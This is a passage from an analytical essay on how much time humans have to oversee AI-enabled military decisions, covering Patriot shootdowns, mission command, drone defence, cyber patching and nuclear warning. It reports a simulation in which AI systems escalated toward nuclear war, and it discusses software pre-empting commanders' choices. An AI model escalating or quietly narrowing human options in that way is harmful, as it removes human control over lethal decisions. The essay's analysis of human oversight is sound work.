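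The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the aircraft sent no signal identifying it as friendly. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and fired in self-defence, so a human was in the loop.

In the F/A-18 case, the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for the supposed missile, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once.

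Friendly aircraft flying home were among the most foreseeable events in that war. Hawley writes that tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but that the Army had neither fixed it nor prepared crews for it. Even when a case is foreseeable, someone has to have thought about it and changed the rule or the training accordingly.

The limits were also too broad. The British inquiry found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were based on many types from around the world, not on the threat from Iraq. The captain makes a similar mistake when he lowers his speed threshold to cover another missile, because the rule then covers friendly jets too.

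An expiry date would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the battery shot it down in the first days of the war. But the settings were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war the crews were fighting. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. It reasoned that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could kill someone. For example, if they made two million observations and one in a million led to a mistaken shot, the expected number of shootdowns would be two.

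People could have stopped both engagements, at least in principle. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, and in the other engagement the standby setting prevented a launch until someone changed it without realising what would follow. Hawley thinks automation had turned crews from operators into supervisors, a job that demands more expertise, while the Army continued to train them in routine drills and encouraged them to trust the system. The power to withdraw a machine's authority is therefore of little use to someone who doesn't know when the machine is likely to be wrong or what each switch does.

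### Surprise, interpretation and machine-written rules

Judgments made in advance can fail because war departs from what anyone foresaw. Under the directive, a weapon should stop or ask for human input when it cannot stay within its limits. This works when the weapon can detect the problem, as when it leaves its area or runs out of time. It doesn't help the pilot with the broken transponder, because attacking his jet would break none of the weapon's limits. Surprises of that kind are the hardest to guard against, and a longer list of conditions will catch only those that someone has thought of.

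An order that states only a broad goal, such as "keep the tankers afloat until Sunday", still applies when the enemy does something new, but it leaves the machine to interpret what the commander wants. The machine might sink every fishing boat within reach because one could be carrying a missile, or sacrifice both escort ships to save one tanker. A human captain would know without being told that the commander did not want this.

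John Boyd thought such unspoken understanding was the secret of the German system of command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes his description of a mission as a contract, in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior allows freedom in how to carry it out. Officers who have trained together for years can leave much of that contract unstated. Commanders can't assume that software shares their understanding, so they have to write more down, and the intent starts to turn back into a list of rules. The article recommends criteria for aborting an action and a clear division between human and machine authority. It also notes that people misunderstand or disobey one another's orders too.

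Commanders already ask subordinates to explain, before an operation, how they intend to carry it out, so that any misunderstandings can be found. A commander could likewise test the software on 20 awkward cases and see what it would do in each. The results would not guarantee how it behaved in battle, but they could show beforehand that it would, for example, sink fishing boats.

Software may also write the rules. Just Security describes the company Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Such software could simulate thousands of attacks and recommend the 250-metres-per-second threshold. If the captain signs after a glance, he defers to the software when he approves the rule instead of during an attack, and his mistake affects every shot fired under that rule.

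He isn't forced to defer, however, because he has two days to review the proposal. He should use some of that time to test the rule on real radar tracks, since the software's simulations may omit the damaged jet, just as its rule does. Approving rules in advance gives people time to check them properly, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that some people won't use that time.

### Is intent enough?

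The military historian James Lacey puts more weight on commander's intent than most writers do. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that after 2030, AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any force that keeps people in or even on the loop will lose. He concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever, because commander's intent, knowledge of AI and military education will decide who wins.

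His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He expects it by 2035 even if the most pessimistic forecasts he considers are off by a factor of two. His evidence from current wars is weaker, because neither of his examples shows that a force with people on the loop would lose. He writes that Maven made targeting five times faster, that adding the language model Claude brought another tenfold increase, and that this made 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days possible. He also cites the 20-second checks reported for Lavender.

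Hepworth and colleagues also want people to concentrate on command, but for a different reason. They criticise "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, for assuming that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command", which builds on mission command. A commander states her intent, the outcome she wants and the risk she will accept, and lets subordinates, including machines, work out how to achieve that outcome. In the Australian doctrine they use, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of overseeing how others carry out orders. They think machines can meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. Their chapter illustrates the idea with an imagined operation, so it offers no evidence that the approach works.

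The two proposals differ most over what happens after the commander states her intent. Mission command, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, includes setting constraints and monitoring progress, so she can notice if the machine has misinterpreted her intent and change its orders. Lacey's proposal has nobody on the loop during the opening battle, so her intent would have to be right the first time, and she couldn't withdraw the AI's authority if it wasn't. She could still limit the AI's control in advance, for example to six hours, since Lacey's claim is firmest about the early engagements.

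Lacey's argument also contains a tension. If AI surpasses people at every cognitive task, it could draft a clearer statement of intent than any general, but it could not settle what her country should want from the war or how many ships it should be willing to lose. The general would still have to make those choices before the six hours began.

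## Keeping deliberation at chosen decision points

Rules written in advance cover only what somebody foresaw. A commander can also leave a few important choices open until the operation is under way, and plan the operation so that she has time to consider them when they come. The rest of her force can move at full speed in the meantime.

### The fork in the convoy's route

American planners define a decision point as a place and time at which they expect the commander to make a key decision about the plan. For each one, the staff work out beforehand what her options will be, what she needs to know and by when. In June 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of bad weather, and ships that had already sailed turned back. The plan had allowed for more than one date, so the invasion could still go ahead on 6 June.

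The fleet commander whose convoy is heading for a hostile coast has a decision point where two routes divide. One passes the missile batteries and the other swings wide of them. The convoy will reach the fork at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, 12 hours before the first route would bring it within range. She could choose on Monday, but the enemy may move the batteries again, so she wants to wait for the pictures a drone will take at noon on Wednesday.

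Her analysts need three hours to study the pictures. If she picks the outer route, her staff need four hours to arrange fuel, escorts and air cover, and another half hour to get the orders to the ships. So she would have to decide by 1:30 p.m., an hour and a half before the analysts finish. The table shows what happens as she adds three remedies one by one.

| Change | Analysis reaches her | Last moment to decide | Decision time |
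|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 p.m. | 1:30 p.m. | None |
| Plan the outer route on Tuesday | 3 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. | 2.5 hours |
| Also have software analyse the pictures in 30 minutes | 12:30 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. | 5 hours |
| Also steer a course that keeps both routes open until 9 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 8:30 p.m. | 8 hours |

Suppose she wants two hours to question the analysts and talk to the escort captains. Planning the outer route a day early gives her that time, even without the software. The staff's work on Tuesday may be wasted if she chooses the coastal route, and the course in the last row adds an hour's sailing whichever route she takes. She accepts these drawbacks to keep the choice open.

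### Committing the force in stages

A commander who has to attack can hold part of her force back. Suppose her targets are 200 launchers, ships and radars that would move or shoot back, and 100 buildings. She sends the first wave against the 200 and leaves the buildings until morning. Checking the buildings at seven minutes each takes just under 12 hours of work, which two teams can finish overnight.

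The enemy can use the night too, for example by moving equipment out of the buildings. The pause is worth taking if:

errors caught × harm per error > value of targets lost + losses suffered while waiting

Suppose five buildings lose their value as targets overnight, the check reveals that another is a clinic, and her own side suffers no losses. If bombing the clinic would do 20 times as much harm as a correct strike does good, the pause prevents 20 units of harm and gives up five units of good. If bombing it would do only three times as much harm, she would lose more by waiting than she saved.

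Her own losses depend partly on her defences. If the enemy fires ten missiles an hour at her base and the defences stop 80% of them, two get through for each hour she waits. If the defences stop 95%, one gets through every two hours, so a pause of the same length lets through a quarter as many.

Dispersal also gives her more time to decide. If she keeps 40 aircraft at one base, a single attack could destroy them all, so even a doubtful warning is a reason to launch them at once. If she spreads them over five bases, the same attack could destroy only eight, and she can wait for a second sensor to confirm the warning. Horowitz makes a similar point about nuclear forces, that a government sure it could retaliate has less reason to hurry. But each base needs its own fuel stores, repair crews and guards.

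### What the time is for

A commander who has gained some hours still has to decide which questions to spend them on. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes human judgment more valuable because it makes statistical prediction cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a missile battery. Judgment determines what the outcomes are worth, such as how many merchant ships the fleet may risk to arrive two days sooner. Just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter because people use them together, cheaper prediction creates more occasions for judgment.

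When people can state their judgment precisely beforehand, however, a machine can apply it to many cases, as with the ship's firing rule. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this mostly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and the goals are clear. In strategy and command, data are sparse and the judgments are hard, so people keep the advantage. In intelligence and planning, data are plentiful but the judgments are still hard, so they expect people and machines to work together. They think automation is most dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are poor. The sensors on a weapon programmed to destroy launchers, for instance, may confuse launchers with trucks.

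The essay is a useful guide to where decision points belong, but it doesn't show that anyone will have time to deliberate at them. If software produces 50 predictions an hour and each one needs a person's judgment, judgment becomes more valuable and harder to supply. The essay also treats recent AI mainly as a tool for prediction, whereas language models now draft plans and suggest goals. Software could even predict which option a particular general would choose, and a busy staff might use the prediction instead of asking her. But she may have changed her mind since making the decisions the software was trained on, or the new war may give her new reasons to consider.

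Merel Ekelhof studies where in the process people exercise judgment. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), adapted from a draft of that article, gives the example of an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a wet, cloudy night.

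Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved a compound as the target. The pilot flies close enough for the satellite-guided bomb to reach the compound, but cannot see it. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or work out whether the attack is lawful.

This pilot would have almost nothing to deliberate about in an extra minute before release, but the people who approved the compound might have used an extra day to get new pictures or a second opinion. Ekelhof therefore describes control as distributed among many people at several stages. Her research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and on exercises and wargames she observed.

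The post accepts that planned targeting is too slow for a target that appears suddenly. A pilot sent after one may have too little information to know what kind of target it is. But for planned strikes with strategic effects, the post suggests that the time planning takes can be "a price worth paying".

### Tactical patience

Soldiers use the term "tactical patience" for deliberately waiting to learn more before using force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants armed forces to preserve this practice when they adopt AI decision aids. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* recommends that they consider deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning. The ICRC argues that speed increases the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that people under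 stress are especially likely to rely on a machine's output.

Stewart and Hinds (2023), two of the organisation's advisers, explain in *Algorithms of war* that waiting lets people in a force see more, understand more and develop more options, including not attacking. It may also give the force time to warn civilians, and civilians time to take shelter, collect food and water or leave.

Stewart and Hinds cite the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The general who led US Central Command said his forces "did not have the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life, a picture of who comes and goes around a place and when. Software cannot produce that picture sooner, because the pattern emerges only as people go about their days. Older video of Kabul would have been a poor substitute, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people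 there behaved.

Stewart and Hinds also doubt that faster analysis will leave more time for patience at the end. They quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable" because staff officers come to understand a situation by planning for it. Officers who receive a finished plan have to spend some of the saved time looking for its weaknesses, as with the machine-written plans in the DASH experiments.

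That reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. The software saved two and a half hours, and the fleet commander's analysts could spend one of them looking at the drone's pictures themselves. For the most important decisions, a staff could also sketch its own plan before opening the software's. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment, answering before seeing the machine's answer helped the people most inclined to copy it.

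### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have built pauses into trading that runs too fast for people to follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. During the fall, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds in a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 share index. The selling eased, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. Nobody can deliberate much in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by giving buyers, many of them computer programs, time to return.

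Regulators then brought in longer pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for the whole market. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading in all American shares for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pause gives people time to call one another and find out whether the cause is bad news or a faulty program. The market had four of these pauses in March 2020.

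A badly designed halt can make things worse. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after investors appeared to rush to sell before a halt could lock them in. A force that expects fighting to pause at a known moment has a similar reason to attack just before then.

The comparison with war fails at the most important point, because no central body can halt both sides the way an exchange can stop every trader whose orders pass through its computers. A commander who pauses her own software is more like one trader who stops while the others carry on. In 2010 the exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a strike once it has landed.

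Trading halts are a better model for programs that set each other off within one force than for those of opposing forces. Suppose one program moves aircraft whenever it detects signs of an attack, and another treats the moving aircraft as a sign of an attack. Their headquarters controls both, so it can stop them while someone reviews the situation. Two enemies could agree to pause together, but each would have to trust the other to do it, and without that trust they would still be racing to remove human review.

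### If the machine got there first

Deliberation achieves little if earlier steps have already settled the decision. Geairon writes in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that armed forces now concentrate their AI tools upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks. These are the stages at which Ekelhof found people making the judgments the F-16 pilot relied on. A commander who moves her deliberation upstream may therefore find that software has already narrowed her options.

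Suppose the planning software evaluated 40 options for the convoy and showed the fleet commander only two routes. It dropped the option to wait in port for two days because someone had set it to minimise delay.

Errors can also accumulate when one program uses another's output. If five programs work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A person who checks only the last program's work may miss a mistake that the first one made.

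Automated preparation can narrow a commander's options before she decides. Suppose the software forecasts that she will choose the coastal route for a convoy, so it sends the only available tanker that way on Tuesday night. When she comes to decide on Wednesday, her screen still shows two routes, but the convoy can refuel only on the coastal one. Sending the tanker early saves time if the forecast is right, but it also means the software has made the decision for her.

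She can prevent this by letting software prepare for both routes but requiring her approval for any move that would close one off. If she hasn't answered, the tanker should wait, because a busy headquarters that treats silence as approval will approve many moves without noticing.

To guard against a narrow choice, she can have two officers draw up one option without the software and ask for a list of the options the software rejected and why. For targeting and detention, the ICRC's submission recommends that users check a decision aid's output against all other reasonably available intelligence and never treat it as the sole basis for a legal assessment. These checks take hours of skilled work, so a headquarters can do them for a few decisions a week but not for every target.

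### What waiting costs

The Kabul strike also shows why commanders find it hard to wait. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the officers watching the car believed it was part of another attack. They were wrong, but they had to decide without knowing that, and if they had been right, waiting could have led to many deaths.

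Stewart and Hinds quote the military planning doctrine that there is "little excuse" for inadequate planning when time is available and acting sooner brings no advantage. Hyperwar writers would accept this but reply that acting sooner almost always brings an advantage. Whether it does depends on how soon the target can move.

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* objects that requiring approval for every shot gives up one of the benefits of an autonomous weapon, its ability to act without waiting for slower human thought. This objection is serious for engagement decisions but much weaker for a single command decision such as the convoy's route.

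Headquarters may also unintentionally penalize officers who pause to check. A launcher that escapes during a pause appears in that evening's report, while a strike cancelled after a check leaves no visible evidence. Stewart and Hinds think the most commonly cited reason for using decision aids is probably the promise of a faster tempo than the opponent's. An officer who uses the saved time for checking may look slower than a colleague who uses it to strike more targets. Headquarters could count the errors caught during pauses alongside the targets lost, so that senior officers at least see both.

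Too much deliberation can stop a force from acting. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that spreading judgment among more people gives more of them a veto, which encourages second-guessing and can lead to paralysis. They also expect enemies to attack judgment directly, through deception and disinformation. An enemy who learns where the convoy's routes divide could put decoy batteries on the coast on Wednesday morning, just before the drone takes its pictures. The commander might use her extra hours to discover the trick, or she might study the decoys without realizing they are fake.

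A commander can still deliberate in a fast operation if the alternatives stay workable until she finishes her review, the force waits for her answer, and some of her information comes from outside the software. Meeting these conditions requires longer routes, spare bases and forces held in reserve. It also means missing some targets and, at times, losing people who would have lived if she had acted sooner. She can accept this when choosing a route, but a crew with 16 seconds to stop a missile has no time to deliberate.

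## Which missions leave too little time for a human decision

The hyperwar argument treats war as one activity with one pace. A ship's crew may have 16 seconds to stop a missile, though, while a cabinet may have weeks to decide whether to fight at all. Four questions help to sort the missions between them:

1. How long is the window, and who sets it? A missile's speed sets one kind of deadline. A headquarters that wants every strike finished by dawn sets another, and it can change its mind.
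2. Can anyone foresee the situation well enough to write a rule for it?
3. Can anyone undo a wrong act?
4. What does waiting cost?

A short decision time is a serious problem when the enemy imposes it, nobody foresaw the situation, the action can't be undone, and waiting is dangerous. It does little harm if a captain wrote a good rule two days earlier, or if a technician can reverse the machine's mistake in ten minutes.

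The table applies the first question to nine missions. Two of its figures come from companies that sell defences. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's security consultancy Mandiant (Kutscher 2026), gives a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group breaking into a network and a second taking over. The other figure comes from a sales director at the arms maker L3Harris, who describes defence against small drones in Shephard's *Timelines are measured in seconds*. The last column refers to the four premises: (1) combat moves faster than humans can react, (2) the faster side wins, (3) commanders run out of time, not only gunners, and (4) someone without time to review a machine's proposal must accept it.

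| Mission | Typical window | Source | Who sets it | Premises that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in missile defence | 16 to 78 seconds | Radar-horizon calculation | Enemy, and where the defender puts its sensors | 1 and 2; 4 for the fastest missiles |
| Defence against drone swarms | Seconds, or about 40 for a group detected at 3 km | Shephard; calculation below | Enemy, and the defender's sensors | 1 and 2; 4 when drones outnumber checks |
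| Cyber defence | 22 seconds in some intrusions, days for most patches | Kutscher; US patching rules | Attacker, and the defender's own routine | 1 and 2 during an intrusion |
| Air combat | About 20 seconds for a missile fired from 20 km | Calculation at 1,000 metres per second | Enemy | 1 and 2 at close range |
| Strikes on fleeting targets | 3 to 30 minutes from sighting to firing | Royal United Services Institute | Enemy, by moving | 1 and 2 at times |
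| Strikes on planned targets | 72 to 96 hours, often longer | US Air Force doctrine | Attacker | None, as a rule |
| Campaign planning | Weeks to years | Akita; General Caine on Iran | Mostly the planner | 2 in part |
| Response to nuclear warning | 10 to 30 minutes of missile flight | Altmann and Sauer | Enemy, and the defender's launch policy | 3 |
| Decision to go to war | Days to weeks | The crises of 1914 and 1967 | Both sides | 3 in rare cases |

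In close air combat, software that flies the aircraft doesn't propose actions to the pilot, so the fourth premise hardly applies. Commanders make the larger choices before take-off, including whether crews may fire at aircraft they haven't identified. A pilot who is unsure about a distant aircraft can often turn away and look again.

Limits set in advance can also work for fleeting targets. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map drawn by people. The people who draw such a map need to know who else might be inside its boundaries.

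### Cyber defence and the cost of review

Software can now find a flaw in a program, write a patch and send it to a person for approval. The Cipher Brief's essay argues that if an attacker's software turns the same flaw into a working attack within minutes, human review is in some operations "the step that ensures we lose". ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* likewise calls the human reviewer of AI agents a "systemic vulnerability" when the agents process thousands of data points a second.

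The essay's numbers come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by the security executive Sergej Epp. It measures the time from the publication of a software flaw to the first confirmed attack that uses it. According to the essay, the mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The essay also cites projections that the mean will fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028.

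Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives the yearly figures as of May 2026:

| Year of the flaw | Exploited flaws counted | Median days to attack | Mean days to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 |

These figures support all the essay's past milestones except the one-day mark, because the mean was still 2.4 days in 2026. The median did fall below one day, but that happened in 2024.

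The 2026 figure also rests on 44 flaws, and it is biased low. A flaw published on 1 March could show a delay of at most 71 days by the site's audit on 11 May, while a flaw from 2018 had had eight years to attract a late attack. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists this bias among the site's limitations and adds that the data cover only the flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5% of those published. Most records give a date without an hour, so a same-day attack counts as zero whether it came after one minute or 20 hours. These records can't show whether anyone has reached the one-minute mark.

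The Clock's early figures may be too high. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, argues that few organisations tracked attacks systematically in 2018 and that the publication dates are often later than the real disclosure. He thinks the chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else", though he works on a rival commercial database and says he can't prove it without the raw data. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's researchers put the 2018 average at 63 days, compared with the Clock's 830. Kutscher's latest figure in the Google series is minus seven days, meaning attacks typically begin a week before a patch exists. The trend is probably real because both series fall, but the Google figure fell by only 70 days, compared with about 800 for the Clock.

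*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports much less alarming figures than the Clock, although it comes from VulnCheck, the company whose two databases supply about 93% of the Clock's attack dates. Among 495 flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026, the median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share attacked on or before publication day fell from 29% to 23%, compared with the Clock's 68% for 2026.

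Much of the gap arises because Garrity groups flaws by the year they were first attacked, while the Clock groups them by the year they were published. If attackers first use a 2022 flaw in March 2026, Garrity counts a four-year delay in 2026, and the Clock adds it to 2022. The Clock's newest group can therefore include only flaws that were attacked quickly. Garrity also found about 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, close to his figures for 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck sells data on attacks, so it has little commercial reason to understate them.

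Even if the Clock is right, its figures don't show that the reviewer is the problem. When an attack comes before anyone has disclosed the flaw, there is no patch to review. Review makes the difference only when:

patching time < time to attack < patching time + review time

If a patch takes one hour to write, two to review and five to install, the review extends the total from six hours to eight. That delay matters only if the first attack comes between the sixth and eighth hours. An organisation that normally takes three weeks to install patches would gain far more by installing them faster than by skipping review.

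The US government has shortened its deadlines for fixing security flaws without dropping review. In June 2026, the American cyber defence agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and defer the rest, warning that AI may narrow the time available (CISA, 2026). According to Garrity, the tightest deadline is three days, which leaves time for a two-hour check.

Live intrusions are a better argument for automation. The handover between criminal groups took more than eight hours in 2022 but has since fallen to 22 seconds, which is too short for an analyst to notice and respond. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the change owes more to preparation than to fast decisions. He also reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. That is about 20,000 minutes, so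 an analyst who spends ten minutes on an alert adds little to the delay.

Kutscher's figures cover 2025, and he doesn't think AI directly caused that year's breaches. That may change quickly. The Modern War Institute describes an operation in which AI did the reconnaissance, found the flaws and harvested passwords, while people stepped in at only a few decision points.

Defenders can hand some responses to software because those responses are reversible. Suppose a program disconnects any office laptop that behaves suspiciously, and 90 of its 100 alerts are false. If each false alarm wastes an hour of work and each of the ten real intrusions would have taken 500 hours to clean up, the program loses 90 hours and saves 5,000. The same rule should not apply to the computers that run an air-defence radar during a raid.

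Patches are harder to reverse than they look. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

An article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, proposes a similar division of labour, in which the machine handles the "tactical reflexes" needed to dodge an attack and a commander decides whether the mission is still achieving its goals. A contributor to SecurityWeek is more sceptical of fully autonomous defence and argues that people and AI do best together, the claim that Hill and Gerras dispute. Neither arrangement requires a person to give approval each time a laptop is disconnected.

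### Drone swarms and who authorises the shot

Small drones are slower than missiles, but they can come in large groups. Suppose 30 of them approach a base at 180 km/h, or 50 metres per second. Radar detects them at 3 km, and the guns must stop them at least 500 metres away. The drones cover the distance between those points in 50 seconds, and detecting, aiming and hitting use up ten. An operator who needs five seconds to check each drone on camera can check eight of the 30 in the remaining 40 seconds.

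If the radar could detect them at 10 km, she would have three minutes and could check all 30. She could also make one decision for the whole group, provided her side has kept its aircraft out of that part of the sky.

In 2021, drone swarms too fast for one person to handle were still a future problem. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) quotes Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said his side lacked "the authority to have a human out of the loop". The Pentagon's 2023 directive leaves more room for some defences against massed attack.

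In newer systems, the human decision comes at different points. In April 2026 the US Army tested Golden Shield, a network meant to protect armoured brigades. The U.S. Army's *1st Cavalry Division tests 'Golden Shield' counter-drone system* reports that a sensor on one vehicle classified a drone as hostile and sent an engagement command to an autonomous weapon on another, which destroyed the drone. DroneXL's *Army Tests Golden Shield Anti-Drone Net at Fort Hood* (2026) says this happened "without a human pulling the trigger". A soldier may still have chosen the automatic setting beforehand or been watching with the power to stop the engagement.

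CURTAIN CALL, which US Africa Command tested in California a few weeks later, keeps a person in the loop. Cameras and other sensors alert an operator, who can then launch a swarm of defending drones (Weiler, 2026, *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test*). In another account of the test, the military news service DVIDS reports that the swarm took off as soon as the operator approved the engagement, so one approval can cover many interceptions.

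Bumblebee V2, a drone that rams and destroys other drones, automates the chase. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force signed a $5.2 million agreement for it in January, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality* (2026). AFCEA reports that the drone's software recognises targets and lets operators skip parts of the piloting. This can leave the operator more attention for choosing the target.

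Other forces are buying and using similar weapons. Business Standard's *Power arcade* (2026) lists a French order for Blaze, an autonomous interceptor, and Ukraine's use of an AI-enabled interceptor against Russian attack drones. *Countering the Swarm* (2025) urges the United States to buy more autonomous defences in bulk, warning that massed Chinese drones could otherwise overwhelm American forces in a war over Taiwan. It also calls for much larger stocks of interceptors, because even good decisions can't help a battery that has run out.

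Shooting down a friendly drone by mistake may waste a few thousand dollars, while shooting down a friendly helicopter kills its crew. A commander could therefore allow automatic fire at anything too small to carry a person and require approval for everything else. She would still have to consider where the bullets and wreckage land, especially near a town.

### Nuclear warning

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the central United States, and one launched from a submarine off the coast may take 10 to 15. Leaders have less time than that to decide, because detecting the launch and passing on orders take up part of the flight. The time is short because of the distance, and automation has little to do with it.

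Suppose sensors and officers need eight minutes to detect and assess an attack, and crews need seven to receive an order and launch their own missiles. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 30 − 8 − 7 = 15 minutes to decide whether to launch before they hit. If they take 12 minutes, his deadline passes three minutes before he hears of the attack. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

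These deadlines apply only to launching land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. Submarines at sea could still retaliate hours later, so a government that relies on submarines can wait for the first explosion to confirm that the attack is real. It could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders while it waits, so it needs successors and communications that can survive the attack. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

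On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and identified the alarm as false within about six minutes. The check worked because the stations' data didn't come from the faulty display.

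On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles below the horizon, so the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to judge the warning without radar confirmation. He reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

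Petrov had almost no time and no independent confirmation, yet he refused to accept the machine's output. His decision is one of the most direct historical counterexamples to the fourth premise. But his reasoning could have been wrong, because a surprise attack on Soviet leaders might have begun with only a few missiles. He later put the odds that he was right at about even. He also did not control any weapons, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them.

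Several governments have since promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision. Russia had made no equivalent pledge by then.

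Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the "Dead Hand". By most accounts, it would let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. Some people who worked on it said it was meant to reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders could wait for proof of an attack knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. If so, automation gave leaders more time to decide, but with the risk that a sensor error could lead to a mistaken launch.

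The pledges do not specify how many minutes the person must have, and the word "informing" leaves room for software to prepare the warning that person sees. Hill and Gerras asked in September 2026 whether an AI designed to minimise human risk might decide more compassionately than a leader who merely has AI advice. But Akita reports that in the King's College London simulation, the AI systems escalated to the brink of full-scale nuclear war in about three quarters of the 21 scenarios. A kinder or more cautious AI would also depend on the warning data, which in 1983 showed five missiles that did not exist.

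### Planned strikes and campaigns

A useful check for planned strikes is what would happen if the decision came a day later. The US Air Force issues orders for each day's flying, so a target that misses Tuesday's orders can usually go into Wednesday's. A bridge will still be there the next day, and the delay matters only if, for example, an enemy division is about to cross it. Most lists of fixed targets contain only a few such cases, and the staff can review those first. Attackers can also choose the timing of a planned strike, as they did on the opening day of the war with Iran.

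The enemy sets some of the deadlines in a campaign plan. If a besieged garrison has food for ten days and a relief force needs four to reach it, the commander has six days to decide whether to send one, and software that writes her plan in a minute doesn't shorten that time.

Rivals can still force planners to hurry. Akita quotes General Wayne Eyre, Canada's former chief of the defence staff, who said that recognising a threat, forming a policy and carrying it out could take decades in peacetime and now takes weeks. A force that needs a year to respond to a new kind of drone may lose to one that needs a month. This supports a version of the second premise, but a month still gives people time to meet, run trials and reconsider.

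### The decision to go to war

Governments have often deliberated for weeks before wars that opened very fast. Egypt began moving troops into Sinai in mid-May 1967, and the Israeli cabinet argued about its response until it voted for war on 4 June. Israel's plan depended on speed and surprise, but it did not require the cabinet to decide quickly. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force in about three hours.

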